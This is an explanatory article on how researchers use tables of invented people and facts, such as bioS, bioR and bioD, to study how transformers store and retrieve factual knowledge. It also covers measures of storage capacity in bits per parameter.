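# Tables of invented facts as a simplified model of factual knowledge in transformers

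## Facts as rows and columns, and why researchers use invented ones

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes which word is likely to come next. A model trained on enough text will complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", without being given a database of landmarks. Training has stored the fact somewhere in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network. To study how models store and retrieve facts, researchers often train small models on invented ones. They draw up a table of imaginary people, write it out as text, train a model on the text and then query it.

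A very small table of this kind looks like this:

| Entity | Birth city | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Voss | Princeton | Halden Shipping |
| Mara Okafor | Lyon | Northgate Foods |
| Tobias Voss | Lyon | Halden Shipping |

Each row is an *entity*, each column is an *attribute*, and the content of a cell is a *value*. Some papers call these the subject, relation and object. A *fact* is one filled cell, written as a triple such as (Mara Voss, birth city, Princeton). The table holds six facts. Neither "Mara" nor "Voss" alone identifies a row, so a model has to combine the two names. Two of the three people were born in Lyon, so a model that always answered "Lyon" would get two of the three birth cities right without learning anything about any individual.

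### What a transformer does with a sentence

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. Given "Mara Voss was born in", a transformer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words (a rare surname may take several). It then looks up an *embedding* for each token, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers, each with two parts, then updates these vectors. The *attention* part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own parameters. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

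Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Princeton" should have the highest probability.

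Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Mara" cannot contain anything about "Voss". The last token of the name is the earliest position where the model can identify the right row of the table.

The model is trained to predict the next token. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, computes a loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token) and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. *Pretraining* is the long first run, starting from random parameters. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts, such as questions with their answers. BERT, the model in the earliest studies below, is a slightly different kind of transformer that fills in a blank and can use the words on both sides.

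### What a test on real facts cannot settle

The idea that such a model might replace a database goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They turned facts from Wikidata and other collections into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. On the largest part of the test, about 34,000 facts covering 41 attributes, the larger version of BERT did so 32.3% of the time. A conventional extraction system that was given the sentences stating the facts did only slightly better, at 33.8%.

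In the same results, a baseline that always gave an attribute's most common value, regardless of the entity, scored 22.0%. For attributes where an entity can have several values and a value can belong to several entities, BERT scored only slightly higher than the baseline, at 24.3% against 22.0%. Much of BERT's score could therefore come from favoring common answers.

BERT can also guess some answers from the names in the questions. *E-BERT* (2019) reports that BERT's score fell by about 8% on a version of the test that leaves out questions whose entity names give away the answer. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) mentions that BERT tends to predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian, even when this is false. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT had trained on Wikipedia, probably including the sentences behind some of the test facts, and might have learned little more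 than which words tend to occur together.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) explain why it is hard to tell how a model trained on web text arrives at a correct answer. A model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may have been trained on a biography of Lincoln and extracted the city from what it stored, or it may be repeating an answer that appeared with that question in the web text. The output is the same in both cases. Deleting the question from the training data and training again does not help much, because the filter would also have to catch close variants, more complicated versions in French, and versions in broken English.

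The facts in real text are also hard to count. Heinzerling and Inui (2020) point out in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* that it is unclear how many facts even a single Wikipedia article expresses. Researchers therefore can't say what share of the facts in its training text a model holds. It is also hard to determine how often a particular fact appeared in that text. Petroni and colleagues had to rebuild BERT's training corpus from its sources before they could count how often each name occurred in it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that, with modern corpora, a model's exposure to a given fact is nearly impossible to estimate even when the developer releases the data.

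An invented table removes all three obstacles. Because Mara Voss is invented, nobody on the web has asked where she was born. An experimenter can train a model on all three biographies, add questions and answers about Mara Okafor and Tobias Voss, and hold back the questions about Mara Voss. If the model then answers those well above the rate of guessing (which takes many more than three people to establish), it has extracted the answers from the biographies. The number of facts is rows times columns, and the number of exposures is how many times the experimenter includes each biography. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of pretraining with four-bit numbers, divides its invented people into nine equal groups that appear once, twice, four times and so on up to 256 times, some of them in a stream of real web text. If the experimenter draws values independently of names, as that study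 does, a name like "Voss" gives no clue to a value like "Princeton".

### From Wikidata statements to invented people

Researchers arrived at this design in steps. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) describes a scaled-down BERT pretrained from scratch on only short synthetic triples. The experiments tested whether the model could infer unseen facts by rules such as symmetry and inversion. Because the researchers controlled all the training data, they could separate facts the model had inferred from facts it had seen.

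Heinzerling and Inui wrote a sentence template, such as "S was born in O", for each of the 100 most frequent attributes in Wikidata. They filled the templates with entities to produce up to 10 million statements about as many as 6 million entities, then trained models until the models reproduced the statements or stopped improving. Every statement was one fact, so the facts could be counted. But the facts were true, so a model could still get hints about a value from the entity's name. The storage tests also had no held-out data, because the queries were the training statements with the last piece missing. Heinzerling and Inui separately tested whether a model that had stored "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" could also complete "Barack Obama is from". It could when the two wordings were very similar, and otherwise needed some examples of the new wording first.

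Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the real entities with 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, including birth date, birth city, university and employer. A program draws the values independently at random, except for the city of work, which follows from the employer. They pretrained models from scratch on biographies of these people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Most of the models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. With the plainest version of the data, the models could recite the biographies but answered almost none of the test questions. The design has since become fairly standard, and both *What the Loss Curve Misses* and *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) build on it.

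### Memorisation and knowledge

A model that can recite a biography but cannot answer a question about it has stored something, but "memorise" is too loose a term to describe what it stored. Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as information that a model has stored about its training data, abstracted from the form in which it appeared. Having the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" available is memorisation, whereas knowledge means being able to use the fact in other contexts.

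Zucchet and colleagues turn the definition into a measurement by splitting the sentence patterns into training and test patterns separately for each person. Say the training text gives Mara Voss's birth city only in the pattern "was born in", while other people's biographies also use "is a native of". They then test whether the model continues "Mara Voss is a native of" with "Princeton". Training included both the pattern and the fact, but never together, so the model can't succeed by reciting a training sentence. *Memorisation* in this sense is reproducing the training text as it was worded, and *extraction* is giving the right value when the prompt takes a form in which that fact never appeared in training. Asking real questions would require fine-tuning the model repeatedly during training, so they score its prediction of the value inside a biography as a proxy for question answering.

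Papers use "memorisation" and "knowledge" in different ways. For Heinzerling and Inui, a model has memorised a fact if it can complete the training statement. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "verbatim" from "factual" memorisation, and the latter is close to what Zucchet and colleagues call knowledge. The *FICTIONALQA* experiments use documents about made-up events, written to resemble web pages, and suggest that the conditions that favour one kind of memorisation need not favour the other.

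### How real models recall a fact

Whether any of this applies to ordinary language models depends on how those models handle facts. In the standard account, when a model processes the prompt "Mara Voss was born in", attention in the early layers gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "Voss". MLPs then add the person's attributes, including her employer and birth city, to the vector at that position. Information from "was born in" reaches the final position of the prompt, and attention in later layers uses it to select the birth city from the vector at "Voss" and bring it to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

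Some of the main evidence for the account comes from causal tracing by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts. Then they ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of the entity's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original vector at a single position and layer. Restoring it at the last token of the name in layer 15, out of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 points. When they restored only the output of one part of a layer at that position, the gain was up to 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store the facts and that later attention copies the result to the end of the prompt.

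Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, came at the same process by blocking parts of it in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J:

- Cutting the attention from the last position to the name, in the middle and upper layers, reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting the attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers.
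- They translated the vector at the last name token into its 50 closest vocabulary entries. In the upper layers nearly half of these were words that Wikipedia uses about the entity ("Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for Iron Man). Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.
- For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer had the right answer as the top entry of its output at the last position. In the name's own vector the same answer ranked around 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it and not just passing it along.

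The two studies differ over what attention contributes. Meng and colleagues treat it as copying information. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the cases where attention delivered the answer in GPT-2, the parameters of some attention head encoded the link between entity and value, which would mean that attention also stores facts.

The account has become more complicated over time, though Popovič and Färber (2026) still describe it as the canonical picture in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up in favor of the right answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, early attention contributed more,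 although one of their tests did not show this and they saw it only after switching to a cruder intervention.

The most serious challenge to the account comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that has to process the entity before the model can give the answer. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the necessary processing at the name is finished by about the fifth layer on average, which fits the account. But each fact takes several layers, often with gaps between them, and for 80.1% of the facts a second, deeper set of layers would also work. The researchers call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading. It remains open whether the model uses the deeper set when nobody interferes with its processing. Geva,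 Choe and Hochman, each with their colleagues, took their prompts from a dataset that Meng's group had compiled and kept only those the model completed correctly, so the account describes only successful recall.

Zucchet and colleagues say their most important reason for using invented biographies is that small models trained on them store and use knowledge in much the same way as large models do. Their evidence is mainly about location. In both settings, a person's attributes can be found at the last token of the name. This similarity is real, but it doesn't show that the two settings also agree on how many facts fit into a model, how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, or what happens to old facts when the model learns new ones.

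Each of these needs its own check, and such checks are usually imperfect. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. They then found the same order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For those two models, though, they had to use the amount of public coverage as a proxy for exposure, because nobody can count exposure in real data. Every result from an invented table therefore raises the question of whether it also holds for models trained on real text, and how anyone could tell.

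## How the table is generated and turned into training text

Allen-Zhu and Li call the template-based biographies of their 100,000 invented people bioS. A short program produces them in five steps.

1. **Names.** The program draws a first, a middle and a last name from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000, which allows 160 million full names. If a full name has already come up, it draws again. Otherwise about 30 pairs of people would share a name and have conflicting rows.
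2. **Values.** For each person it draws a birth date (200 years × 12 months × 28 days), one of 200 US birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. Every draw is uniform and independent, and the work city is simply that of the employer's headquarters.
3. **Templates.** Each attribute has its own list of 46 to 52 sentence patterns. The program picks one per cell and fills it in.
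4. **Order.** In the plainest version the six sentences always come in the same order, starting with the birth date. In other versions the program shuffles them.
5. **Concatenation.** The sentences form a biography of about 73 tokens. The program then strings together biographies of randomly chosen people, with a marker between them, into sequences of 512 tokens. One sequence therefore covers about seven unrelated people.

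The procedure doesn't check whether the biographies are plausible. One sample describes a man born in 2088 who worked for United Airlines. A model that starts from random parameters has no other knowledge for this to contradict, and a rule that made the biographies plausible would let one cell help predict another. Apart from the work city, no cell currently does. Leaving names aside, there are about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rows, so each row contains roughly 47 bits of information.

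The same row can produce very different text. Here are two versions of the row for Mara Voss from the small table above:

> Mara Voss spent her early years in Princeton. She had a professional role at Halden Shipping.

> Mara Voss currently works for Halden Shipping. Mara Voss is a native of Princeton.

The two versions differ in wording and sentence order. In the first, the employer follows a pronoun, so the model has to connect "She" with a name in the previous sentence. In the second, the full name comes right before each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li independently vary how many biographies each person gets, whether the sentences are reordered, and whether the full name replaces the pronouns. They tried 15 combinations because these choices greatly affect whether a model can answer questions afterwards.

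### Longer runs, freer prose and random strings

In a later paper on how much a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li enlarged bioS to as many as 20 million people and had the program write a new biography each time a person came up. With about 50 templates for each of six attributes and 720 possible orders, each person has some 11 trillion possible biographies. The same fact can therefore appear 1,000 times in training, almost never in the same paragraph twice. They compared this with bioS-simple, a version in which each person has one fixed paragraph that is repeated at every exposure. The comparison separates the number of exposures to a fact from the repetition of its text, since the two usually occur together in a real corpus.

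All these sentences still come from a few hundred patterns. To get closer to real prose, Allen-Zhu and Li also asked Llama, an existing language model, to write a 50-word biography from each row. They call the result bioR. Llama sometimes left out an attribute, so they sampled again until all six appeared. In the later paper, each person has 40 such rewrites. The prose is much more varied, so for the first experiments they used a model with 302 million parameters instead of 124 million to allow for the added difficulty.

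Because Llama writes the bioR text, the experimenter knows only approximately what it states. Llama added that one woman was a vice president and had three children, neither of which is in the table. It also changed facts that are in the table: in two of the three examples in the paper's appendix, the city where the person worked became the city where the person lives. The text still passes the check because the value is present, even though it now belongs to a different attribute.

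bioD goes the other way and gives up on meaningful values. Its attributes have names like "ID 7", its values are random strings, and Allen-Zhu and Li describe it with six numbers, bioD(*N*, *K*, *C*, *D*, *L*, *T*):

- *N* is the number of people, and *K* the number of attributes each person has.
- *C* is the number of chunks in a value. A birth date, for instance, has three: month, day and year.
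- *D* is the number of different chunks that an attribute allows. A passport number would need a large *D* and a gender a small one.
- *L* is the length of a chunk in tokens.
- *T* is the number of different tokens from which the chunks are made.

Suppose *T* is the 26 letters, *L* is 3, *D* is 10 and *C* is 2. The program generates ten three-letter strings for each attribute and fills each cell with two draws from that attribute's ten strings, so a sentence might read "Mara Voss's ID 1 is qtz, bbk". Each cell has 10² = 100 possible values. The model also has to learn which ten of the 17,576 possible strings are in use for each attribute, much as a model trained on bioS has to learn the names of the 300 universities.

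With biographies, the experimenter can easily vary only the number of people, but bioD allows everything else to vary too. Allen-Zhu and Li tried 1 to 50 attributes, chunks of 1 to 50 tokens, and 10 to 10,000 chunks per attribute. A result that holds across that range is unlikely to depend on the particular lists of cities and employers in bioS.

### Making the loss measure knowledge

Most of the words in a biography carry no facts about the person. Learning to continue "received mentorship and guidance from" with "faculty members" lowers a model's average loss without teaching it anything about anyone. Both groups therefore look at the loss on the tokens that make up a value. Even that can be hard to interpret for bioS. One of its biographies contains the sentence "She calls Palmdale, CA her birthplace." The model has to predict "Palmdale" right after "She calls", before it reaches "birthplace",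 the word that identifies the attribute. A high loss there could mean that the model hasn't learned the city, or that it can't infer that a birth city comes next.

Zucchet and colleagues rebuilt the templates to remove this ambiguity. They had a language model write 25 for each attribute and made sure by hand that the person's name and the attribute both come before the value. Every sentence repeats the full name. They also tokenized each template before inserting names and values. Otherwise, the tokenizer might merge a year with the full stop after it, and the loss on that token would depend partly on punctuation. With these templates, a model that had learned the whole table could reach zero loss on the values.

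For each person, 5 of the 25 are *held-out templates*, which serve only to test for extraction. The score is the *attribute loss*. For a biography with six values $v_1, \dots, v_6$ it is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{a=1}^{6}\ \sum_{t \in v_a} -\log p(t \mid \text{all tokens before } t)$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one value and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole value. Zucchet and colleagues don't divide it by the number of tokens, so that they can compare it with the loss of a model that merely guesses well.

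That comparison point is the *no-knowledge baseline*. Imagine a model that knows exactly how often each value occurs in a column but nothing about any individual. The best it can do is to give each value $v$ its true frequency $p(v)$, and its average loss is then the entropy of the column:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

In the small table, two of three people were born in Lyon and one in Princeton, so the baseline for birth city is about 0.64 with natural logarithms. When all values are equally common, the baseline is the logarithm of the number of values. Zucchet and colleagues draw values from their own lists, including 800 world cities and 500 companies, and their baseline averaged over six attributes is about 6.8. A model with a loss below that must have learned something about particular people.

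The last step holds only if the rest of the biography doesn't help predict the attribute. In bioS, the employer appears before the work city, so a model could beat the baseline on the work city by learning where companies have their headquarters. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the work city with a current place of residence, drawn independently of the employer.

### Facts without sentences

For a mathematical proof, or for a search over hundreds of small models, even template English is a nuisance. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, reduce a fact to three tokens: a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an answer *a\**(*s*, *r*). These are the entity, attribute and value under other names. To make a training sequence, they put the subject and the relation at two random positions, fill the remaining positions with meaningless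 noise tokens, add an end marker and then the answer. For Mara Voss, written as a single token, this could be

> noise · Mara-Voss · noise · noise · birth-city · noise · end marker · Princeton

The noise stands in for the words in a sentence that are irrelevant to the fact. Because of the noise, the model has to use attention to find the two relevant tokens before it can look up the fact.

In this task, each relation has its own set of at most *D* answers, and no answer belongs to two relations, so a company is never also a city. (This *D* counts whole answers, unlike the *D* in bioD.) A model that uses the relation but not the subject to predict the answer can reduce its loss to log *D*, the token-only counterpart of the no-knowledge baseline.

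*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) omits both the noise and the separate answer sets. Its table has 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. Each relation is a random one-to-one map from the subjects onto the same set of 4,096 values, so every value appears exactly once in every column. The cells in a column are not strictly independent, because no value repeats, but with thousands of rows this hardly helps with guessing.

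Whether relations share their values changes what the model has to compute. Suppose each relation has its own set of values. The token "Mara Voss" can add support for everything in her row, Princeton and Halden Shipping. The token "birth city" can add support for every city in its column, Princeton and Lyon. Only Princeton gets support from both, so addition finds the answer. One of the constructions in the proof by Nichani and colleagues works this way.

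Now suppose the second column is home city instead of employer. Mara Voss was born in Princeton and lives in Lyon, and Tobias Voss was born in Lyon and lives in Princeton. Each name and each relation supports both cities. To get Mara's two cells right, "birth city" has to favor Princeton over Lyon more strongly than "home city" does, but to get Tobias's right, it has to do so less strongly. No sum of separate contributions from the name and the relation can satisfy both requirements, so the model needs a step in which the relation selects among the subject's values.

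Models that are too small make mistakes that fit this analysis. With 16 relations and embeddings of 48 numbers, a model trained by Ravfogel and colleagues got 59% of the facts right. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's value for a different relation, which a random wrong answer would do about 0.4% of the time. Biographies have some columns that share values and others that don't. In the version by Zucchet and colleagues, birthplace and residence come from the same list of 800 cities, while the majors and companies don't overlap.

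Using bare tokens simplifies the training text, but it also removes the distinction between memorising a fact and extracting it. In the experiments in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), the model always reads a subject and a relation and has to output the object. There is no second wording in which to test a fact, so the experiments measure memorisation and can't measure extraction. Nichani's setup has some variety because the noise changes from one sequence to the next. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) adds more by giving each relation several interchangeable tokens, which imitate multiple templates, and then tests the model on prompts that contain none of those tokens.

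### Cells that determine other cells

In all the tables so far, a row says nothing about any other row. Real facts about people often do: if Mara Voss is married to Tobias Voss, then Tobias Voss is married to Mara Voss. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, built biographies with 39 relations for a study of questions that take several steps to answer. Many of the values are themselves people with rows of their own. One sample row gives Allison Hill a boss, a roommate, a classmate and a child, along with a pet called Whiskers. Eight relations, such as spouse and sibling, are symmetric. Others come in inverse pairs, such as parent and child or boss and employee. (The text mentions eight such pairs, but the paper's list of relations contains only four.)

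Basareh and colleagues test the same idea on bare triples. They generate one table of independent facts, one with symmetric relations, and one with two-step rules, in which two facts together imply a third. The work city in bioS follows a two-step rule, since it is implied by a person's employer and the employer's headquarters.

Tables with linked facts are more realistic, but it is harder to count the information in them. Two cells linked by marriage hold only one fact's worth of information, so rows times columns overstates how much there is to learn. The no-knowledge baseline also no longer applies strictly, because a model could beat it on Tobias's row after learning only Mara's. Cheng and colleagues start from Qwen models already trained on real text. These models don't have to learn what "spouse" means from the table, which is closer to how people use language models. But their earlier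 training text may have included real people who share a name with an invented person, such as Allison Hill.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Naturalness | Independence of cells | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li | English from about 50 templates per attribute | Independent except for the work city | Answers to held-out questions; in the later paper, bits stored |
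| bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li | Free prose by Llama, with unplanned additions | Same table as bioS | Same as bioS |
| bioD, Allen-Zhu and Li | One English sentence pattern around random strings | Independent | Bits stored, as the size and variety of values change |
| Biographies by Zucchet and colleagues | English from 25 templates per attribute, name and attribute always first | Independent | Loss and accuracy on values in held-out templates |
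| Noisy sequences by Nichani and colleagues | Bare tokens among noise | Independent, with separate values for each relation | Number of facts a model gets at least 99% right |
| One-to-one maps by Ravfogel and colleagues | Bare triples | Independent between relations; no repeats within one | Accuracy over all pairs of subject and relation |
| Triples by Basareh and colleagues | Bare triples | Independent in one version, linked by rules in two others | Smallest model that gets every training fact right |
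| Biographies by Cheng and colleagues | English from three templates per relation, read by a pretrained model | Linked by symmetric and inverse relations | Exact answers to questions of two to five steps |

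## How many facts a model can store

Counting facts is a poor way to measure how much a model has stored, because some facts contain more information than others. In bioS, a birth date has 67,200 possible values and a pronoun has two. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore measure storage in bits. Specifying one of $n$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 16 for the date and exactly 1 for the pronoun.

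### The size of a table in bits

For bioD, the table of random strings, they give this upper bound on the number of bits needed to write the whole table down:

$$B_{\text{names}} + B_{\text{cells}} + B_{\text{lists}}$$

Each term is the price of one part of the table. Below, $N_0$ is the number of possible names, and the other letters have the same meaning as before:

- $B_{\text{names}} = N\log_2(N_0/N)$ pays for the names. Writing $N$ names one after another would take $N\log_2 N_0$ bits, but the order of the rows carries no information, and dropping it saves about $N\log_2 N$.
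- $B_{\text{cells}} = NKC\log_2 D$ pays for the cells. There are $N \times K$ cells with $C$ chunks in each, and every chunk is a choice among $D$ possibilities.
- $B_{\text{lists}} = KD\log_2(T^L/D)$ pays for the lists of permitted chunks. Each attribute uses $D$ of the $T^L$ strings that the alphabet allows, again in no particular order.

In the earlier example, each attribute has a list of ten three-letter strings, and each cell contains two of them. A cell takes $2\log_2 10 \approx 6.6$ bits, and the list takes about 108. With 100,000 people, the cells for one attribute take 664,000 bits, so the list adds very little to the total. A model has to learn the list only once, but it has to learn a separate cell for each person.

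Allen-Zhu and Li leave the lists out of their count for bioS. The birth date takes 16.04 bits, the birth city 7.64, the university 8.23, the major 6.64, the employer 8.04 and the pronoun 1, for about 47.6 bits per person. The work city adds nothing because the employer determines it. With 160 million possible names and 100,000 people, each name adds $\log_2 1{,}600 \approx 10.6$ bits, bringing the total to about 58 bits per person.

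The whole table then holds about 5.8 million bits, or a little over 700 kilobytes. If a model can store two bits per parameter, which is roughly what the experiments below found, three million parameters are enough to store the table. Most of the models in the original bioS experiments had about 124 million parameters, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the cases where they recited biographies but failed to answer questions about them.

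### Reading the stored bits from the loss

Nobody can open a weight matrix and count the facts in it. The estimate comes from the model's predictions instead, by comparing its loss with the no-knowledge baseline. The *capacity ratio* for bioS is

$$R = \frac{N\left(\log_2 N_0 - \dfrac{p_1}{\ln 2}\right) + N\left(\log_2 S_0 - \dfrac{p_2}{\ln 2}\right)}{P}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of values, so that $\log_2 S_0$ is the 47.6 bits from above. $p_1$ is the model's average loss on a full name, and $p_2$ its average loss on all of a person's values together. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts a loss in natural logarithms into bits.

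Suppose a model has to predict which of 200 cities Mara Voss was born in, and the answer is Princeton. A model that knows nothing about her and guesses evenly is 7.64 bits short of certainty. A model that gives Princeton a probability of one half is only one bit short, so it gets credit for the other 6.64 bits even though its knowledge is partial. But a model that gives Princeton a probability of one in a thousand is almost 10 bits short, so its credit is about −2.3 bits, which is worse than guessing evenly. Negative credit becomes important below.

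For names, however, even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on each name is at least $\log N$, and each name contributes at most $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits.

A counting argument relates this to the model's parameters. A model whose parameters take up $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ different states. If training can produce a model that reproduces any one of $M$ equally likely tables, there must be at least $M$ states, so $b$ is at least $\log_2 M$. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version for imperfect models, in which the losses determine how much of the table counts. For a model that makes no errors, their result matches the upper bound except for small terms. The argument needs random tables because a programmer could build any single table into the model's code and store nothing in the parameters. The argument also limits the capacity ratio, which can't exceed about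 8 for a model with 8-bit parameters.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained slightly modernised GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on bioS tables of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models saw each person 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The models learned a table almost perfectly if it held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference as long as a model had at least two layers.

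The figure also changed little under large changes to the data. It was slightly lower when each person had one fixed paragraph and when Llama wrote the text as free prose. In bioD it was at least 2 in every setting. The models could also use most of the knowledge they stored from bioS. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, they answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they completed the biographies. Only models right at their storage limit did worse on the questions, by a factor of about 1.2.

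With less training (100 exposures instead of 1,000), the ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Mixing irrelevant text into the training data can lower it much further.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. The comparison is much less well supported than the storage figure, because they don't measure how much knowledge the texts contain. They estimate the texts at no more than about 20.5 billion words and believe they hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which works out at less than 0.7 bits per word.

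Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, went at the question with real facts and counted them whole. They used a commercial table of 10 million companies with attributes such as founding date and legal representative. A model's capacity, in their definition, is the largest number of facts of which it gets at least 95% exactly right when it receives the training prompt again. It grew in proportion to model size. A line through models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting embeddings, correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. More passes through the data also helped, with diminishing returns:

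$$C = C^* - \alpha\, e^{-\beta \cdot \text{epochs}}$$

$C^*$ is the capacity after unlimited training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly learn any set of facts to the required accuracy. The curve flattened at around 1,000 passes. As a check, the researchers gave a model 1.1 times as many facts as its $C^*$, and it still hadn't learned them all accurately after 3,000 passes.

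These results confirm that storage grows linearly with model size and that filling it takes about 1,000 repetitions, here with real values that depend on one another in many ways. They can't confirm the figure of 2 bits, because nobody has worked out how many bits a company's registered capital or legal representative contains. Lu and colleagues found the same linear relationship for facts from Wikidata. Extrapolating from it, they estimate that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to hold all 15 billion Wikidata statements after 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per statement.

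### Why random tokens give 3.6 bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known competing figure. Its training data are random tokens, with no people or attributes. Each sequence has 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains exactly $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. Because there is no pattern to learn, a model can lower its loss only by memorising.

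Morris and colleagues measure memorisation through compression. A model that assigns a sequence the probability $p$ can be used to encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. They add up these code lengths over the dataset and subtract the total from the dataset's true size, which gives the number of bits the model has memorised. They then enlarge the dataset until this number stops growing, and the plateau is the model's capacity.

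Storage in GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the size of each parameter increased capacity by only about 9%. The conference version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6.

Morris and colleagues report a figure 1.8 times as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's, though they call it slightly larger. The difference in method alone can produce a gap of this size. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models on bioS and scored the same checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with both methods. To adapt the compression method to biographies, they compared how well a model compresses text about people it trained on with how well it compresses text about unseen people from the same generator.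 For their 16-bit models, the compression method gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as the capacity ratio.

The compression method's higher estimates can include more than the contents of the table. Paudel and Sheshappanavar sized their tables to contain 2.25 bits per parameter, names included, yet the method gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for two of the model sizes. The researchers think the excess is information about the individuals outside the six scored attributes, though they haven't broken it down by token. The comparison with unseen people probably also contributes. A trained model tends to make confident but wrong predictions about people who weren't in its training data, so it compresses their data worse than a well-calibrated model would. This exaggerates the difference between seen and unseen people.

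Neither explanation works for the original experiment with random tokens, where the information content of the data is known exactly and the 3.6 bits are real information about the training set. Longer training may explain part of the gap. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or roughly 20,000 passes over a dataset just large enough to fill their biggest model, compared with 1,000 exposures in bioS. The tasks also differ, since a model of random tokens needs to continue a sequence only from its own beginning, while a model of biographies has to find a value from a name and an attribute in any wording. The relevant number for facts in the sense of this research is therefore 2 bits, while 3.6 bits is a measure of how much arbitrary text a model can hold.

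### Fewer bits per weight

Storing 2 bits of fact in a 16-bit parameter looks wasteful, so Allen-Zhu and Li tried *quantisation*, rounding each parameter to one of a few permitted values. Rounding finished models to 8 bits (int8) barely reduced the knowledge they stored, so each 8-bit parameter held 2 bits of knowledge, a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) reduced the knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need quantisation during training, so that the models can adapt to the coarser values as they learn.

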